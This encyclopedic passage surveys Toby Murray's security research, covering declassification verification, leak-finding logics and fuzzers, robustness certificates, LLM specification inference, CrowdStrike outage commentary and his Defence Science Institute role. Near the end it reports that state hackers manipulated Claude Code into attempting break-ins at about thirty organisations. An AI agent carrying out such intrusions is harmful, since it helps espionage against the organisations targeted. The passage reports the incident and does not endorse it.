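In the 2023 method, a verifier called Verdeca first shows that the program reveals only what its assume statements release. An audit then proves that the policy permits each release.

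Their introductory example is a program that collects private numbers and publishes the average. The policy allows this once there are at least six:

if length(inputs) ≥ 6, then sum(inputs) / length(inputs) may become public

The program does not store the inputs. It keeps a count and a running total, which a lock protects, and it publishes total / count only after testing that count ≥ 6. The programmer therefore supplies a condition for the lock that relates these variables to the history of inputs:

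count = length(inputs) and total = sum(inputs)

The audit is now simple because the test and the condition together imply that length(inputs) ≥ 6, and total / count is the average that the policy allows. If the program tested for five inputs instead, the audit would fail.

A successful audit does not make the policy a good one. This policy permits the program to publish the average of the first six numbers and then the average of the first seven. Someone who sees both can multiply each average by its count and subtract, which gives the seventh person's number to within a few units. (The program rounds its averages, or the result would be exact.)

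The method's larger case studies include an auction server that keeps the highest bid hidden until bidding closes, a version of the word game Wordle that reveals only the feedback for each guess, a location service with a limited privacy budget, and a program that learns from private data. Murray and his co-authors report that these are about ten times the size of any concurrent program previously verified for secure declassification.

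Verdeca also assumes a stronger attacker than VERONICA does, one who can see how long the program runs, which branches it takes and which memory addresses it uses, so it again forbids branches on secrets. The programmer must write the policy, the assume statements and the other annotations, and must trust the library functions, the operating system's scheduler and the automatic solver that Verdeca uses. Verdeca treats C's integers as if they could never overflow, so overflow needs a separate check.

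### Finding leaks instead of ruling them out

A verifier may reject a program because the program has a leak, because the programmer left out an annotation, or because the program branches on a secret in a harmless way that the rules forbid. The failed proof does not show which of these is the cause, which makes these tools frustrating to use on existing code with no annotations.

Insecurity Separation Logic, which Murray and his collaborators published in 2023, is designed to prove programs insecure rather than secure. A proof of noninterference must cover every pair of secrets, but a proof of insecurity needs only one pair that leads to different public outputs. The analysis can therefore use under-approximation, which means ignoring any number of possible runs as long as the ones it keeps can really happen.

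According to Murray's University of Melbourne (2024) staff page, his group implemented the logic in its own tool, Underflow, and in an extension to Infer, a program analyser from Meta. Underflow looks for leaks and memory errors in C code. It is compositional, so it can analyse parts of a program separately and combine the results. Because the logic is under-approximate, a leak it derives should be real, provided its model of C matches the actual machine. If Underflow finds nothing, the program may still leak in a run it did not analyse.

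Fuzzing means finding bugs by running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. One advantage over proof is that it runs the real program, so it does not need a correct model of the compiler or the processor. Its weakness is coverage, because even a million inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and a concurrent program can behave differently on the same input depending on when the system switches threads.

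Legion, another tool from the group, combines fuzzing with concolic testing, which computes inputs that make a program follow a chosen path. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play games such as Go, to select where to explore next.

A fuzzer also has to recognise a bug when its inputs trigger one. Most fuzzers watch for crashes, but a program that leaks data usually keeps running normally. EDEFuzz, by Murray's doctoral student Lianglu Pan with Thuan Pham, Shaanan Cohney and Murray, detects one kind of leak in web applications, known as excessive data exposure. For example, a website's server might send the browser a seller's name and home address when the page displays only the name. Anyone who inspects the server's response can then read the address.

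EDEFuzz deletes a piece of data from the server's response, loads the page again with the altered response, and compares the two pages. If they look the same, the page did not need that data, and EDEFuzz reports it. The test does not need a list of what counts as secret or access to the server's code. According to the University of Melbourne page, it is the first mechanical method for detecting these flaws. The paper won a Distinguished Paper award in 2024 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference.

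The comparison shows only that the page did not need the data. A person still has to decide whether the data was sensitive, since it might be a harmless product code. EDEFuzz can also miss sensitive data, such as an address that the page displays to a visitor who has no right to see it, because deleting the address changes the page.

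## Research group, present role and public views on AI

As of 2026, Murray is a professor in the University of Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems and director of the Defence Science Institute, which connects university researchers with the Australian military and its suppliers. He was still an associate professor when EDEFuzz won its award in 2024, and his university home page listed him as the institute's deputy director in July 2024. He apparently became director before his promotion to professor, since his Startup Daily biography calls him both director and associate professor.

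### The Defence Science Institute

The Defence Science Institute describes itself as a "gateway" to Australia's defence science, and much of its work is introducing people to one another. It assembles research teams from different disciplines and publishes a directory of expertise and facilities at universities in Victoria and Tasmania. In November 2025 it was also sharing defence tenders, a call for proposals from the American research agency DARPA, and an online tool that helps small firms assess whether they are ready to supply the military.

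It also funds some research. It and its counterpart in New South Wales, the Defence Innovation Network, awarded nearly $1.2 million to three projects on working under water. The teams, from universities in three states, are developing sensors, communications and navigation.

The institute began inside the University of Melbourne in 2010. LittleSis, a user-edited database of organisations, lists its funders as the Victorian government, the Defence Science and Technology Group and member universities. It still appears to be legally part of the university, since the supplier directory ICN Gateway lists it under the university's business number. Murray's university profile records a Victorian government contract for the institute from 2026 to 2028 and a pilot project in Tasmania dating from 2024. His job therefore keeps him in contact with the Defence Science and Technology Group, the successor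 to DSTO, where he started out.

### The Melbourne group

Security researchers at the University of Melbourne work on both attacks and defences. According to the university's *Security and Privacy* page, their work ranges from web interfaces and machine-learning models down to firmware and hardware. In mid-2025 the group's faculty were Murray, Olya Ohrimenko, Shaanan Cohney, Thuan Pham, Benjamin Rubinstein and Xingliang Yuan. The group also had ten doctoral students and four postdocs, and Robert Sison was among its former members.

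Murray's work with Pham is mostly on fuzzing. In one project, funded by Google, they and Rubinstein study what stops a fuzzer from getting further into a program. In another, they work with Cohney on embedded devices, which have little computing power and whose source code researchers can rarely obtain.

Murray has moved towards data privacy in his work with Ohrimenko. In 2024 they and the doctoral student Pengbo Yan published a method for verifying oblivious algorithms, whose memory accesses reveal nothing about the data they process. Many of these algorithms hide their accesses by making random choices, so the accesses can differ between runs even when the data is the same. The proof therefore has to show that the probabilities of the accesses do not depend on the data, and comparing two runs, as COVERN does, is not enough.

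Another 2024 paper, with Jiankai Jin as first author, concerns differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a database's answers. Each answer still reveals a little about the data, so the system keeps a budget and stops answering when the budget runs out. If the budget allows ten questions, an attacker who can restore the system from an old copy can ask ten, restore it, and ask the same ten again, because the restored system has no record of the earlier answers. After enough repeats, the attacker can average the answers and most of the noise cancels out. The paper's remedy is to preserve the record of the budget when the system is restored.

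Murray's former postdocs include Gidon Ernst, who went to LMU Munich, and Mukesh Tiwari, who joined the faculty at Swansea University. Aaron Bembenek, who earned his doctorate at Harvard under Stephen Chong, came to Melbourne as a postdoc to work on combining formal methods and machine learning.

As of July 2024, Murray was an associate editor of *IEEE Security & Privacy* and *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*. He also belonged to the International Federation for Information Processing's working groups on the theory of security analysis and on programming methodology. At the university, he advised on research integrity and regularly chaired academic misconduct hearings. For an algorithms course he taught in 2021 and 2022, he wrote Algovis, a free tool that lets students watch an algorithm run and try variations on it.

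### Neural networks and language models

Bembenek's post was part of Cybersecurity Assurance for Teams of Computers and Humans, a project that spans six universities in Australia and the United States. Murray, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein are its Melbourne researchers. The university lists the Australian grant as starting in 2021, under the title "Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams". The grant comes through a scheme that supports Australian partners in research funded by the US Department of Defense.

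People who work alongside software of this kind need some grounds for relying on it, and part of the difficulty is that neural networks can be easy to fool. A network that classifies files or images gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. An attacker can often change the result by altering the input very slightly. A robustness certificate rules this out for a given input x and a given size of change ε:

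if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then label(x′) = label(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Like noninterference, the property compares two runs and requires the same result from both. Testing cannot establish it, because there are far too many inputs within distance ε to try.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which Murray co-wrote, presented a program that issues such certificates, with a proof that the program is correct. It relies on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a network's output can change when its input moves a certain distance. Suppose L is a bound for the gap between two scores, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap by at most L × d. The label is safe if its lead over every other label is large enough:

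lead > L × ε

Suppose a network labels a file as malware, scoring that label 1.2 higher than "harmless", and L is 4. A change of size 0.2 can reduce this lead by at most 0.8, so the program issues a certificate. For a change of size 0.4, the bound allows a reduction of 1.6, which is more than the lead, so the program doesn't issue one. The label might still be safe, because L is only an upper limit and the lead could fall by less.

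Earlier verified work mostly dealt with each input separately, and could require new symbolic reasoning for every output or every value of ε. The 2025 design builds on a training method by Klas Leino and colleagues and has two stages. The first computes the Lipschitz bounds once, because they depend only on the network. The second only has to compare the scores each time the network produces an output. Murray and his co-authors verified both stages, including the algorithms that compute the bounds, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verification matters here because a bug in an unverified certifier could make it issue false certificates.

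The method applies to dense ReLU networks, which are fairly simple and lack many of the components of a modern language model. A certificate also does not show that the label is right, since a network that classified every file as harmless would be perfectly robust but would miss every harmful file.

Murray has also studied how well language models understand programs. Verification tools such as SecC need specifications, which are formal statements of what a program does. Writing them is slow, and it would help if a model could do it. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), another paper he co-wrote, tested how well models could write specifications for programs they were given, a task researchers call specification inference.

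The statements must be true, and they must also be complete enough to be useful. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. "The result is in the list" is true, but a program that always returned the first number would satisfy it too. The specification also has to state that no number in the list is larger. If the program uses a loop, the verifier needs one more fact, which must hold each time round:

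best = the largest of the first i numbers

The models did well on programs with simple structure but poorly on loops. They were also unreliable when the researchers rewrote a program without changing its meaning, which suggests they relied partly on how the code looked.

A related 2025 paper that Murray co-wrote applied the same kind of test to models that repair bugs, and examined whether the rewritten programs were natural. A model's failure on code that no programmer would write may not matter much in practice.

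Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what they can do now.

The value of a proof still depends on the specification. If a model proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error, it has shown much less than that the program does what its users expect. Specification inference does not fully solve this problem even when the model makes no mistakes, because a specification taken from the code describes what the code does, including its bugs, and somebody still has to decide whether the program should do that.

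Murray's own research includes a more modest use of language models. One of his 2024 research contracts is on improving the fuzz drivers that models write. A fuzz driver is a small program that feeds a fuzzer's inputs to a software library, which cannot run by itself. If a driver calls the library wrongly, the fuzzer may report crashes caused by the driver itself.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Murray writes fairly often for the general public, usually after a security or software failure. He wrote about the 2022 data breach at the phone company Optus. His most widely reported comments concerned the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to Falcon, a security product from the American company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of hospitals, banks and airports.

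That day, Murray (2024) explained in *What is CrowdStrike Falcon and what does it do?* why a security product could do so much damage. Falcon monitors which programs a computer runs, which files they open and what they send over the internet. It must also be able to step in, for example by cutting off a connection to a hacker. It therefore needs extensive privileges and close integration with Windows, so a fault in Falcon can crash the whole computer. Murray found it ironic that security professionals had spent years urging organisations to install such tools.

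A week later, he and his colleague Suelette Dreyfus argued in a question-and-answer article for the university's magazine, Pursuit (2024), that CrowdStrike should have tested the update on computers with many different configurations, then released it to a small fraction of customers before sending it to the rest. They described these as basic ideas and could not see why the company had not followed them.

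Murray and Dreyfus also argued that tools like Falcon should not be so tightly integrated into the core of Windows. CrowdStrike released a fix after about an hour, but the affected computers had already crashed and could not download it. Restarting them set off the bug again, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If Falcon had been separate from the core, it could have crashed without stopping Windows. Microkernels such as seL4 keep most services outside the core for much the same reason. Murray and Dreyfus thought CrowdStrike's plan for preventing another outage was insufficient because it did not include separating Falcon from the core.

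Both proposals face reasonable objections. Falcon's update was meant to detect new threats, and a staged release leaves most customers without that protection for longer. In this case the gap could have been short, because the fault appeared at once and a delay of even an hour or two would have spared most of the machines. Separation is harder because a security tool inside the core can see more and is more difficult to switch off for malware that has taken over the rest of the computer. A tool outside the core can see and block only what Windows allows. Vendors therefore cannot simply move their products out, which Murray and Dreyfus acknowledged when they asked vendors to redesign their software with Microsoft.

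Keeping security tools out of the operating system's core would also protect less against an attack than against an accident, because a tool with permission to watch everything on a computer would be very useful to a spy even outside the core. Murray and Dreyfus warned that hostile states would have learned from the outage that they could compromise millions of important computers by hacking CrowdStrike and sending out a malicious update.

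### AI in cyberattacks and in research training

Murray has also written about Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a hacking group had used its Claude AI models for espionage. Anthropic, an American company, detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into trying to break into about thirty organisations around the world. According to The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025), the targets included technology firms and government agencies, and people did as little as 10 to 20 percent of the work.

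The effect on defenders is less clear than the percentage suggests. Security experts had expected fully autonomous attacks to be 12 to 18 months away, and Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) concluded that the wait had become shorter. But it also noted that state hackers had long had the advantage without AI, and that Chinese state hackers had maintained persistent access to American systems. If a group can already get into most of its targets, automation may save it labour without giving it access to many new ones.

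Uren (2025) argued in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that speed and scale are themselves an advantage for attackers who want to hack everything and do not much mind being noticed. Uren expected Western governments to keep to slower and quieter methods. If Uren is right, the organisations with the most to worry about are those that were never worth a skilled hacker's time before.

In March 2026 Murray wrote about AI in universities in an article for The Conversation titled "A PhD is an apprenticeship in research – we can't let AI take that away". On this view, a doctorate is meant to train a researcher, and the thesis is partly a by-product. A student who has AI do the work may produce a thesis without getting the training.

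Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* raises some of the same concerns but gives more weight to what students might gain. Some students have always had better supervision and more informal help than others, and AI tools could offer some of that support to students who lack it. Some scientists already treat AI systems as junior collaborators and get results in minutes that would have taken a graduate student a week or a month. Data & Society acknowledges that students then have to judge the tools' output before they have learned the judgement that doing the work was supposed to teach.

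Murray's doctorate is some evidence that the two can go together. He used FDR to do the checking, but he had to work out for himself which definition of noninterference was worth checking. Whether students today would still learn to do this probably depends on whether they hand it to a machine too.
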